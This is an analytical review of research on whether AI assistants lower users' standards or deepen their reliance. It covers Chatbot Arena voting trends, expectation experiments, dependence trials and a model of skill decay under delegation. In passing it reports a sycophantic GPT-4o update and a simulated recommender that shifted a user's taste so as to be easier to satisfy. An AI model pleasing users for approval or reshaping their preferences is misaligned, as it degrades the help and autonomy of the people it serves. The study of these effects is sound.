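Competition gives a company some reason not to lower its users' standards, because someone who has learned to accept mediocre answers will accept them from a rival too. But if an assistant has two years of a user's plans and preferences in its memory, switching is hard even when a rival gives better answers. Competition therefore probably discourages companies from lowering users' standards more than it discourages them from making users dependent on a particular assistant.

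OpenAI's behaviour under pressure fits this fairly well. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). Newsday reported that Altman asked in a memo for more work on speed, reliability and personalization. All three can make the product better, but personalization also gives people a reason to stay.

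Customers who check results also limit the incentive. A firm that buys an assistant for its programmers can run the code and will notice if it fails, however pleased the programmers are. The person who renews the contract may never use the assistant, so changing the users' standards wouldn't change hers. OpenAI says its long-term focus is on products people and businesses find valuable enough to pay for, and its January 2026 plan limited advertisements to the free and cheapest tiers. But many individual subscribers pay without checking much, and a subscriber who depends on the product is worth as much to the company as one who has tested it carefully.

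When a program checks the model's work, for example by running tests on its code, the reward doesn't depend on the user, so the model can't affect its score by changing the user's expectations. OpenAI lists correctness among its reward signals, along with helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. But as long as approval is one of the signals, a model can still gain by pleasing people, and the GPT-4o update suggests that a fairly small change in the mix of signals can matter.

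Only some requests can also be checked automatically. In the booking conversations that Williams and colleagues simulated, a program could have looked up whether the ticket existed, but there is no such test for advice on whether to leave a husband. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. At Meta, training on hearts increased them most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where there is usually no correct answer to check against.

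## Lower expectations of answer quality

When no program can check an answer, the user decides whether it is good enough. If her standard falls as she keeps using an assistant, its developer can keep her satisfied with worse answers. In psychologists' theories of how such standards change, a standard can rise as easily as it can fall.

Adaptation-level theory, which Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book, holds that people judge things against a reference point formed by everything similar they have experienced. An ordinary answer disappoints after a year of excellent ones but may impress after a year of poor ones. Expectation-confirmation theory comes from consumer research. Richard Oliver argued in 1980 that satisfaction depends on how a product performs compared with what the customer expected. Researchers have since applied the theory to software, usually by tracking what people expect of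 one product as they use it. Helson's reference point covers a whole category, so a better rival can make people judge an unchanged product more harshly.

The word "expectation" can mean a prediction or a standard. A commuter may predict that her train will be late and still find lateness unacceptable. Similarly, users can learn to anticipate an assistant's mistakes and still reject them. Predicting worse answers makes users easier to satisfy only if they also lower their standards.

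In Chen and colleagues' verdict model, a voter's standard for answer quality is the acceptance threshold *r*. She rejects both answers when the better one appears to fall below *r*, so she becomes easier to satisfy if *r* falls or if she notices fewer flaws.

### A million votes on unchanged models

People often complain that an assistant has got worse. Sometimes they are right, because companies do change the model behind a product's name. To find out whether the people judging also change, Chen and colleagues studied votes on models that had stayed the same. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and can choose either one, call it a tie, or vote "both are bad". Visitors learn which models they were judging only after they vote, so a model's reputation can't sway them.

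The researchers kept the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, meaning either dated releases that the vendor says do not change, such as gpt-4-0613, or open models with a single published set of weights. They then compared votes on each pair of models only with votes on the same pair at other times. Overall, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and within the same pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

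Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so this trend is pieced together from many overlapping periods. Fourteen pairs allow a simpler check because each received at least fifty votes between May and October 2023 and at least fifty more between February and August 2024. These voters had become harder to satisfy by the second period, with the share of "both are bad" votes rising in all fourteen pairs and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

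Voters' choices between the two answers changed much less. When they did pick a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. If they had been getting careless, that share should have fallen toward half. It did fall by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and has been roughly level only since that December.

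The rise also appears when each voter is compared with herself, even when she judges the same two models more than a month apart. A change in who voted, such as enthusiasts voting first and sceptics arriving later, therefore does not fully explain it. People who cast their first recorded vote in 2024 were also harsher on a given pair of models than those who cast theirs in 2023. The 2024 newcomers may have brought a higher standard from using other assistants, as Helson's theory would predict.

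| Votes compared | Monthly change in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair | +1.71 |
| Votes from 2024 only | +1.91 |
| Easy English prompts with a single answer | +1.30 |
| Two dated OpenAI or Anthropic models | +1.41 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | +1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to the voting page | +1.03 |
| Same voter over time | +1.90 |
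| Same voter on the same pair | +2.30 |
| First votes, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

Several of these rows test explanations other than a change in voters' standards. The rise persists among easy prompts and in each of the seven most common languages, which suggests that it is not only due to people asking harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do. It also appears in models whose answer lengths stayed stable. Those lengths would usually have changed if a company had altered the hidden instructions or length limits around a supposedly fixed model. Verdicts also grew harsher between the 56 changes to the website's design.

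Rejections also rose significantly for seventeen of eighteen models with plenty of votes, which would be unlikely if each had deteriorated separately. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the shared drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the verdicts on that model. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

Meanwhile the models on the site improved so much that a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all contests at the start of the period and 20.6% at the end. Psychologists call this sort of pattern a hedonic treadmill, in which people get used to each improvement and are then about as satisfied as before.

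### How far the votes can be trusted

The main result is convincing for Arena's voters, but they are unusual in choosing to spend time comparing chatbots. They may care more about quality than someone who wants an email written quickly. The site identifies voters by network address, so votes attributed to one person may come from several people in a household or office. The votes also stop in August 2024, before most of today's assistants existed.

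The log contains no prompts, only labels for features such as language and difficulty, and these labels explain about 2% of the variation in votes. Prompts could have become harder in ways that the labels miss. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if the unrecorded features had shifted as strongly as the recorded ones, all features together would need to explain about twelve times as much of the variation as the recorded ones do now to cancel the trend. Harder prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though they could explain part of it.

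The votes also don't show why people became pickier. Each vote records a rejection, which could come from a higher threshold or from closer scrutiny. Average model quality on the site rose almost linearly over time, so the effect of exposure to better models can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over those months. For example, the novelty of chatbots may have worn off. Voters were not harsher on the vote right after they saw a strong model. This is consistent with a reference point that moves slowly, but also with explanations that don't involve other models.

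The main limitation of this evidence on whether users become easier to satisfy is that the assistants on the market kept improving. Adaptation-level theory predicts that standards will rise in such a market, so a rise doesn't show that they can never fall. Arena's voters also saw two answers each time, whereas someone who uses only one assistant seldom sees the better answer she could have had.

### When a standard could fall

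An illustration with invented numbers shows when the reverse could happen. Suppose the share of users satisfied with an answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−10(*q* − *r*))),

so that half are satisfied when quality exactly matches the threshold. In each period, *r* moves 20% of the way toward the average quality that users have been getting. An assistant with a quality of 0.7 has been their only one for years, so *r* is also 0.7. The provider then saves money by cutting quality to 0.6.

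| Time | Satisfied, sole provider | Satisfied, with a rival at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 50% | 50% |
| Immediately after | 27% | 27% |
| Five periods later | 42% | 27% |
| In the long run | 50% | 27% |

With only one provider, users' threshold falls from 0.7 toward 0.6 and satisfaction recovers, although the answers stay worse. In the other column, users start getting half their answers from a rival with a quality of 0.8 when the cut happens. The average quality they get is still 0.7, so their threshold doesn't change and satisfaction with the first assistant stays at 27%. If the rival improved to 0.9, the average would rise to 0.75 and satisfaction with the first assistant would drop to 18%. This last case resembles Arena, where the models stayed the same while the public was seeing better ones.

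For the sole provider, the cut in quality passes the cost test because cheaper answers eventually produce the same satisfaction as before. The one-off loss of satisfaction is equal to about 2.4 periods at the old level, while the savings continue for as long as the users stay. A provider that looks many periods ahead might therefore make the cut, but one that looks only one period ahead might never do so. Similarly, the simulated recommender accepted lower satisfaction at first in order to shift the user's taste towards something easier to satisfy.

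However, in this illustration a system rewarded only for user satisfaction gains nothing by lowering quality, waiting for users to adjust, and then restoring quality, because the extra satisfaction after quality returns exactly cancels the earlier loss. The incentive to lower quality comes from the cost of producing good answers. It would therefore affect a company deciding whether to run a cheaper model much more than a model trained to earn good ratings.

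The illustration also probably overstates how easily users adapt. In it, users get used to worse answers as quickly as to better ones, and nobody unsubscribes in the meantime. Customer satisfaction research cited by Chen and colleagues has found that falling short of expectations affects satisfaction more than exceeding them, so some disappointed users would presumably leave before they adjusted. A user's threshold depends on what the answer is for as well as on experience. A solicitor who has seen a hundred sloppy contracts from her assistant still needs one that will hold up in court. Standards may also fall in one respect while rising in another, as when someone used to instant answers comes to care more about speed than depth.

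Many people have another assistant to compare with. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the previous six months. However, respondents were recruited mostly through technology forums, where people are more likely than most to try several products, and those who had tried a second assistant may get far fewer than half their answers from it.

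The survey also provides weak evidence that trying rival assistants affects users' standards. The 100 respondents whose first assistant was ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16 out of 5, while the 39 who had tried another one first gave it 2.82. The second group may have been judging ChatGPT by the standard of whatever they used before. People who began with ChatGPT and disliked it may also have stopped using it and dropped out of the comparison.

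### Noticing fewer flaws

The users in the illustration notice every flaw. Suppose that a flawless answer has a quality of 1 and each flaw a user notices takes off 0.1. The first assistant's answers have four flaws each and its rival's have two. A user who notices all of them sees qualities of 0.6 and 0.8, as in the illustration. A user who notices only half sees 0.8 and 0.9. Even after their thresholds have adjusted to the average of the two, 38% of users who notice half the flaws will be satisfied with the worse assistant, compared with 27% of those who notice every flaw. Competition protects them less because they see a smaller difference between the assistants.

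The most detailed evidence on when people check AI answers comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. The researchers asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to describe three occasions when they had done so, and collected 936 usable examples. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of them (59%). Thinking critically could mean checking an answer, but also setting a clear goal or rewriting a prompt.

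Participants reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task. Each additional point of confidence, on a five-point scale, roughly halved the odds that they reported any. This would lower the overall rate of 59% to about 42%. Each point of confidence in their own ability raised the odds by about 30%, and confidence in their ability to evaluate the output had a similar effect. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for confidence in the particular task.

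The survey can't establish that confidence in AI makes people careless. Someone who asks an assistant to fix the punctuation in a memo may have good reason to be confident and little reason to check. Lee and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so the answers don't show whether the same person checks less after a year of use. They also relied on self-reports, and people can't reliably report errors they didn't notice.

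Eighty-three participants gave trusting or relying on the AI as a reason for not thinking critically. Forty-four mentioned a lack of time, including a sales representative who risked losing their job if they missed a daily quota. Fifty-eight had trouble inspecting answers, often because they didn't know the subject. People can therefore check less because they face a deadline or an unfamiliar topic, and those facing a deadline might check more once it passes.

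Another 72 participants had difficulty getting the AI to improve a poor response. One, whose colleagues had criticized a document that ChatGPT helped write, said she didn't know how she could have made the text better. In the verdict model, someone like her accepts a mediocre answer because her threshold is low, but it may be low only because she can't get a better one. She would presumably take a better answer if offered one. In the background to their survey, Lee and colleagues mention the related problem of people accepting a solution that is correct but only good enough. This is probably the closest thing to lower expectations in ordinary work, but the survey did not measure how often it happens.

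Many participants were demanding. More than a third described checking answers against outside sources or their own knowledge, and one said ChatGPT's drafts for his company's website were clichéd and boring and needed heavy editing. But participants said evaluating work took less effort with AI in 55% of the examples where the question applied, and more effort in 16%. The lower effort could be because the assistant helped with the checking or because people checked less. An answer's confident tone may also affect how many errors people catch, regardless of how carefully they intend to check.

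### What people hear about a model before they use it

If lower expectations made people easier to please, a company might benefit from describing its product modestly. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea. Each of the 162 participants read a page introducing their assigned model, one of six from OpenAI and Anthropic, before using it. A third read an accurate page. Another third read about a better model than the one they would use, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that they had GPT-5. The rest read about a worse model.

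Overselling the model raised people's ratings of it before they used it, and underselling lowered them. Oversold participants initially rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for undersold participants. Everyone then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Afterwards, as expectation-confirmation theory predicts, oversold participants lowered their ratings and undersold participants raised theirs, but the gap did not fully close.

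A modest description produced pleasant surprises, but it left people no more satisfied than a boastful one. The threshold model helps explain why, since a description may change how good an answer looks as well as how good it needs to be to satisfy people. An answer from a supposedly inferior model may look worse from the start. Arena's voters could not be influenced this way because they voted before they knew the models' names.

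Whether the model had met participants' expectations predicted how their ratings changed, but the quality of what they had produced did not. That quality depended on which model they used, with no detectable effect of how the model was described. The evidence on quality is somewhat shaky, because GPT-5 did the scoring and human raters agreed only modestly with it and with one another. In the acronym task, participants submitted versions about twice as similar to the model's own wording when the model had been oversold to them as when it had been undersold. People who think a model is excellent may be readier to accept its output without scrutiny.

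The experiment lasted one session, so it can't show what happens to expectations over months of use. In *Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025), 450 crowd workers used ChatGPT for a decision, such as how to rank three diets, and said after each answer whether it had met their expectations. Frequent ChatGPT users were more likely than infrequent ones to say that an answer met or exceeded their expectations. They also read about 17% more text per second than people who used ChatGPT rarely or never. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, daily ChatGPT users were also more satisfied than others (3.89 versus 3.28 out of 5).

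This result could mean that regular use lowers people's standards or makes them skim, but it seems at least as likely that people who like ChatGPT's answers use it more often. Participants in the experiment also didn't all judge the same answers. Frequent users wrote different prompts, revised them more freely, and may have got better answers as a result. Liu and colleagues suggest that familiarity brings expectations into line with what the system can do. That would change what users predict about the assistant without necessarily lowering their standards.

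Participants in Liu and colleagues' study wrote longer and more varied prompts after a disappointing answer, rather than simply settling for less. However, the study required everyone to write at least four prompts, so participants could not give up after one bad answer.

On Arena, voters with at least ten earlier votes were harsher than less experienced voters in the same month, which is the opposite of the pattern among frequent ChatGPT users. The difference may come from what each group was used to. Arena's regulars kept trying new models, while people who use ChatGPT every day may have little to compare it with. The difference may equally come from how the two studies measured satisfaction. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could decide between such explanations. Researchers would give people stronger or weaker AI for similar tasks, then have everyone rate the same saved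 pairs of answers, with a follow-up later. If some of the saved answers contained known errors, the ratings would also show whether people had lowered their standards or stopped noticing the mistakes.

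## Growing reliance on the assistant

A teacher used to ask a colleague how to word difficult emails to parents, and now she asks an assistant. She may have switched because the assistant gives better advice than it did a year ago, in which case her growing reliance is justified. She may do it out of habit, opening the assistant before thinking about whom to ask. Or she may now prefer the assistant, and would choose it even if her colleague were free and gave equally good advice.

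A usage log would look the same in all three cases, but only a new preference for the assistant is clearly preference drift. Justified reliance requires no change in what the user wants, and Huang and Vishnoi's model produces it from a difference in skill alone.

### Telling the reasons apart

An experimenter could separate the three by changing the teacher's situation and watching what she does.

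| Reason for more use | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Justified reliance | Make the assistant worse, or the colleague easier to reach | She soon uses the assistant less |
| Habit | Block the assistant for some weeks, then restore it | She uses it less afterwards, though it is as good as before |
| Changed preference | Assign some people to the assistant and others to a colleague, then offer everyone both | People who had the assistant choose it more often, even when both give equally good help |

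It is hard to test whether a teacher's preferences have changed after a month with the assistant, because she also learns in that time how good it is. A break from the assistant doesn't isolate the effect of habit either, since she might rediscover during the break how helpful her colleague is.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to block AI assistants for 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The block lasted either fourteen days or one day. They mainly studied loneliness, which fell slightly more in the group with the longer break, but they also checked how much participants used AI two weeks after the experiment ended.

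The long-break group reported spending about 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the other group. However, among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. People may have overestimated how much they had cut down. The records give little support to the idea that habit sustained much of their use, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

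Some participants had alternatives to AI that they had stopped using. When the long-break group described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. The break had no detectable effect on how long people worked.

### Choosing an AI again after five minutes

The five-minute experiments by Shi and colleagues come closest to the test for a changed preference. The researchers randomly paired people with an AI or a human stranger regardless of their stated choices, so some people who had wanted a human got an AI. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The final analysis covered 944 people.

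| Assigned partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

People who had talked to an AI had about 2.8 times the odds of choosing one afterwards as people who had not. Among people who had wanted a human, the reported coefficient also implies that those who got the AI had more than three times the odds of choosing an AI next time as those who got a human.

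About one in six of the people who talked to a human moved toward choosing people, which seems to account for most of the gap. The before and after figures are not strictly comparable, because the human option was "another participant" in the first question and "a human stranger" in the second. Still, the experiments don't show that conversations with AI are unusually good at winning people over.

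Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, what they expected from each kind of partner and then what they got. Those who talked to the AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected, a large effect (0.91 standard deviations). Those among them who had wanted a human later rated the AI's support about as highly as people who had chosen AI rated it before the conversation. Participants found the human strangers 1.23 points less judgmental than they had feared, but no more supportive than they had expected. Those who had wanted a human and got one were disappointed by the support they received.

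Much of the change in people's choices could therefore come from learning. Someone who discovers that a stranger won't judge her, or that a chatbot can respond sympathetically, may choose differently while still wanting the same kind of listener. The choice was also hypothetical and came right after the conversation, and the alternative was a stranger, which few people with a close friend to call would ordinarily face.

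### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues' longest study ran for 28 days with OpenAI's cooperation. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk to AI or humans about personal issues. They could select both, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

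| Assigned conversations | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Across all participants, preferences shifted slightly toward AI and away from humans, by 0.12 standard deviations each. Preference for AI rose almost as much among people who chose their own topics as in the group that had personal conversations, even though only about a tenth of the free-choice group's conversations were emotional. After adjustment for starting preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.0 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.3 times as high in the free-choice group. But only the personal group moved away from humans significantly more than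 the non-personal group did. The paper's abstract therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that preferences moved toward AI and away from humans only when conversations turned personal.

At the start, 31.6% of the personal group already chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were of similar size, random assignment would very rarely produce such a large gap. The analysis included only 981 of the 1,911 people who completed the opening survey, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Adjusting for starting preferences helps, but it can't remove every difference between the groups.

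*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, had already reported on this trial. The two papers cover different outcomes of the same trial, so they count as one piece of evidence. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. It averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, and they report no general rise over the month.

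The personal group ended with slightly less emotional dependence than the free-choice group after adjusting for time spent, but this difference faded among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Yet the personal group's preferences had shifted the most toward AI. People can apparently come to prefer an AI for certain conversations without feeling that they need it.

Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were more dependent at the end, even after the analysis accounted for their initial dependence. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describe the same trial and report that dependence and problematic use rose significantly among the heaviest users. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so something else, such as a divorce, might have led someone both to talk to the chatbot more and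 to need it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

Participants' daily use changed little over the four weeks, averaging 5.3 minutes, barely above the required five. If daily conversation quickly created a habit, more people would probably have gone beyond the minimum.

The trial also compared text with two voices. People spent more time with the more expressive voice than with text (6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4), but they were less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. This comparison is hard to interpret because it holds time constant, even though the voice itself led people to spend more time. Still, it suggests that a feature can hold people's attention without making them more dependent.

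### Dependence over five days, five weeks and a year

In the summer of 2024, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 people to use an assistant for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks (*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, 2025). These participants discussed subjects such as stress and personal struggles, while another 60 people used AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the assistants and found them more empathetic, but overall dependence did not rise measurably in either group.

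Two individual measures of dependence each rose by about 18%. Distress at being without AI rose in the group assigned to use it, and difficulty cutting down rose in the other group. Since each group changed on a different measure, these increases could easily be due to chance.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of the 149 participants a year later. On a scale from 5 to 20, dependence averaged 7.06 in the group that had been assigned to use AI and 6.58 in the other, and the difference was not significant. With groups this small, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The participants who didn't return were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental-health condition, so the survey may have missed some of those at greatest risk.

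Dependence rose across the whole sample during the year, while both positive and negative feelings about AI weakened. AI may have become an ordinary tool that people needed but no longer had strong feelings about. Habit could also produce this pattern. The five-week assignment can't explain a rise in both groups, and the researchers can't separate changes in people from improvements in the assistants.

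Suh and colleagues also asked about problematic use, such as losing sleep or hiding how much one uses AI. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale. People who used AI to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties tended to score higher, and problematic use was more closely related to this purpose than to how often people used AI. The survey measured purpose and problematic use at the same time, so it can't show which came first. But it gives some reason not to treat frequent use as a sign of dependence.

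In a much shorter study at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had a memory of previous conversations, another had information from a survey about the user, and a third had neither. With all three versions, people felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to take its advice as the days passed. Personalization made little difference to most of these trends.

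Participants who used the version with no personal information, or the one with a memory, also became less comfortable asking people for advice, but those who used the version with survey information did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. This explanation is speculative. The study also lacked a group that used no chatbot, so some of the general changes could come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

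These experiments mostly concern emotional support and personal advice. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages, far less than practical guidance, information or writing. There is much less evidence on how people's delegation of ordinary work changes over time. Suh and colleagues cite one exception, a study by Kobiella and others that returned to a group of knowledge workers after a year. The workers had moved from experimenting with language models to using them more selectively, which does not fit a general drift toward reliance.

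### Reliance in real conversations

Small experiments can easily miss a problem that affects few people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from a week in December 2025. After an initial screening, a language model rated the conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really hers, or act in ways that don't fit her values.

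Each type of severe risk appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common, the risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those about software development.

Some users had Claude write almost everything they said to a romantic partner. They sent its messages with few changes and came back for more, sometimes for over a hundred exchanges. Sharma and colleagues don't count reliance as disempowerment in itself, because someone can defer to advice and still act on their own values. However, conversations with stronger reliance were also more likely to show disempowerment potential.

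The researchers then looked at conversations on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased, particularly after May 2025. Two new Claude models were released around that time, but Sharma and colleagues are unsure what caused the increase. Different people may have started submitting feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The share could rise even if no individual changed, for example, if 2% of last year's users were heavily reliant and 4% of this year's newcomers are.

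Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. This isn't evidence that individual users became easier to satisfy, because it compares ratings of different conversations and doesn't track how the same person's ratings change over time.

Approval was lower in some cases where harm appeared to have already happened. Some users also regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". These people could still judge the advice harshly once they saw its results, so relying on it had not simply removed their standards. Researchers would need to follow the same users for months to find out whether standards change, but privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations.

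### Cheaper to satisfy, or only more frequent

Suppose the teacher asked the assistant ten questions a month last year and accepted six of the answers. Now she asks thirty and accepts eighteen. The provider gets three times as many accepted answers but has to produce three times as many answers to get them. She uses the assistant more, but she is no easier to satisfy, because she still accepts 60% of its answers. If she accepted twenty-four of the thirty and the answers were no better than before, she would be easier to satisfy.

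The five-day study offers weak evidence of this. Participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points per daily session. They rose just as much for the version that retained nothing between sessions, so the chatbot getting to know participants can't explain the increase. But participants may have learned to ask better questions, and the topic changed every day. Their ratings of how appropriate the answers were stayed flat, which suggests they weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

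Akbulut and colleagues also directly tested how carefully participants checked the chatbot's suggestions. Participants asked it for new uses for a household item, believing that a bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. The researchers counted how many impossible suggestions participants accepted and detected no difference between the three versions. Because participants took this test only at the end, the result can't show whether five days of use had made them less careful.

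Shi and colleagues' experiments indicate roughly how much a shift in preference toward AI might raise satisfaction. Among people who talked to an AI, those who had chosen one were more satisfied than those who had wanted a human, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, based on the differences the researchers report. A language model rated the AI's replies to both groups as equally empathetic. People who want to talk to an AI therefore seem to get more satisfaction from similar replies.

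If people who come to prefer AI became as satisfied as those who preferred it from the start, the 11.6-point rise in the personal group would raise average satisfaction by only about 0.09 points. Even this estimate may be too high, because people who chose AI at the outset may like AI more regardless of what they have just experienced.

The teacher's extra questions help a provider that counts return visits, but not one that looks only at the average rating per answer. If she pays a flat monthly subscription, answering them costs the provider more and brings in no extra revenue, unless her reliance makes her less likely to cancel.

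Reliance could make her much easier to satisfy in that last case. If she has stopped asking colleagues and uses the assistant without thinking, she might keep paying even after its quality falls to a level that would once have made her leave. Justified reliance would not have this effect, because she would switch when something else became better. None of these studies lowered an assistant's quality to see whether long-standing users stayed longer than new ones. None compared assistants that differed only in what their training rewarded, so the reward test has not been done either.

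Researchers could also ask how much money people would need to give up their assistant for a week, and repeat the question a year later. The amount would also rise if the assistant improved, so they would have to compare it with how well the assistant performs. Zhao and colleagues offered everyone the same $40 a week and recruited only people willing to accept it, which excluded anyone who relied on ChatGPT too heavily to take the offer.

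## Loss of skill and persistence

A person who hands a task to an assistant for long enough may become worse at doing it herself. This could make her easier to satisfy even if she still wants work of the same quality, because she would do the task less well alone and would notice fewer of the assistant's errors.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the bookkeeper with the tax questions gradually stops using an assistant that is less skilled than she is, so a fall in her own skill lowers the standard the assistant has to meet. If her skill falls from 0.6 to 0.3, she hands more and more work to an assistant with a skill of 0.4, which she used to avoid.

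Suppose the assistant prepares a tax return with four errors, and its user sends back any return in which she notices more than two. When she knew her tax law, she would have caught three of the errors and sent the return back, but now that she is out of practice, she catches one and files it.

People can lose the ability to produce something and still judge it well. Many people who can't cook can tell when a meal is bad. Tax returns are different, because spotting a wrong deduction takes much the same knowledge as working out the right one. Even then, the bookkeeper may realise she is out of practice and pay an accountant to check the return, which would make her harder to satisfy.

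Persistence, meaning how long someone keeps trying at a difficult task, also matters. If a user now gives up after two minutes instead of twenty, doing the job alone is a poor alternative to using the assistant, even if she has lost no skill.

### How skill and delegation change together

Huang and Vishnoi's learner faces many similar tasks, does some herself and delegates the rest. Her skill *θ* runs from 0 to 1 and changes at the rate

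*dθ/dt* = *θ*(1 − *θ*) [(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*],

where *p* is the share of tasks she delegates and Δ is the strength of decay. The term (1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) represents learning from the tasks she does herself, which is faster the further she is from perfect. The term Δ*pθ* represents what she forgets by delegating. The factor *θ*(1 − *θ*) slows all change near either end of the scale. A skill of 0 does not mean that she can do nothing. It stands for the level people fall back to without practice.

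The share she delegates follows the equation already used for the bookkeeper:

*dp/dt* = *κ p*(1 − *p*) [(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θₐ*)²].

In Huang and Vishnoi's standard example, the assistant's skill *θₐ* is 0.5, the strength of decay Δ is 2 and the speed of adjustment *κ* is 3. Suppose the learner starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her tasks. In the skill equation, learning adds 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and forgetting subtracts 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24, a difference of 0.18. Her skill then grows at a rate of 0.18 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.043, and the share of tasks she delegates grows at a rate of 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.36 − 0.25) ≈ 0.069. After a tenth of a unit of time, her skill is about 0.404 and she delegates about 30.7% of her tasks.

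The assistant seems to be helping her so far. Her skill is improving, and her average loss per task is 0.33, compared with 0.36 if she did everything herself. But without the assistant, her skill would be rising at a rate of 0.144, more than three times as fast. An identical learner with no assistant would match the quality of her assisted work after about a quarter of a unit of time, and then surpass it.

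Over many of these small steps, her skill rises to a peak of about 0.43 and then starts to fall. By the time it peaks, she delegates 40% of her tasks. The table compares her with three other learners who also start with a skill of 0.4.

| Learner | What happens to her skill | Long-run skill | Long-run loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates 30% at first, then adjusts | Peaks near 0.43, then falls | 0 | 0.25 |
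| Delegates 20% at first, then adjusts | Overtakes the assistant's | 1 | 0 |
| Always delegates 30% | Levels off | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Never delegates | Rises throughout | 1 | 0 |

Someone who always delegates 30% of her work ends up more skilled than she began, so delegating 30% does not by itself cause a loss of skill. A learner who starts at 30% but adjusts how much she delegates loses skill because the assistant's better results lead her to delegate more. She then practices less, which makes the assistant look even better by comparison. A learner who starts at 20% gets enough practice to overtake the assistant, and then gradually stops using it.

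At a skill of 0.5 and delegation of one third, both rates are zero. This point is a saddle, which attracts learners from some directions and repels them in others. A curve through the saddle divides the possible starting points. Learners who start above it, delegating more, end up with a skill of 0 and delegate everything, while those who start below it end up with a skill of 1 and delegate nothing. The curve rises with skill, so experts can safely delegate more than beginners.

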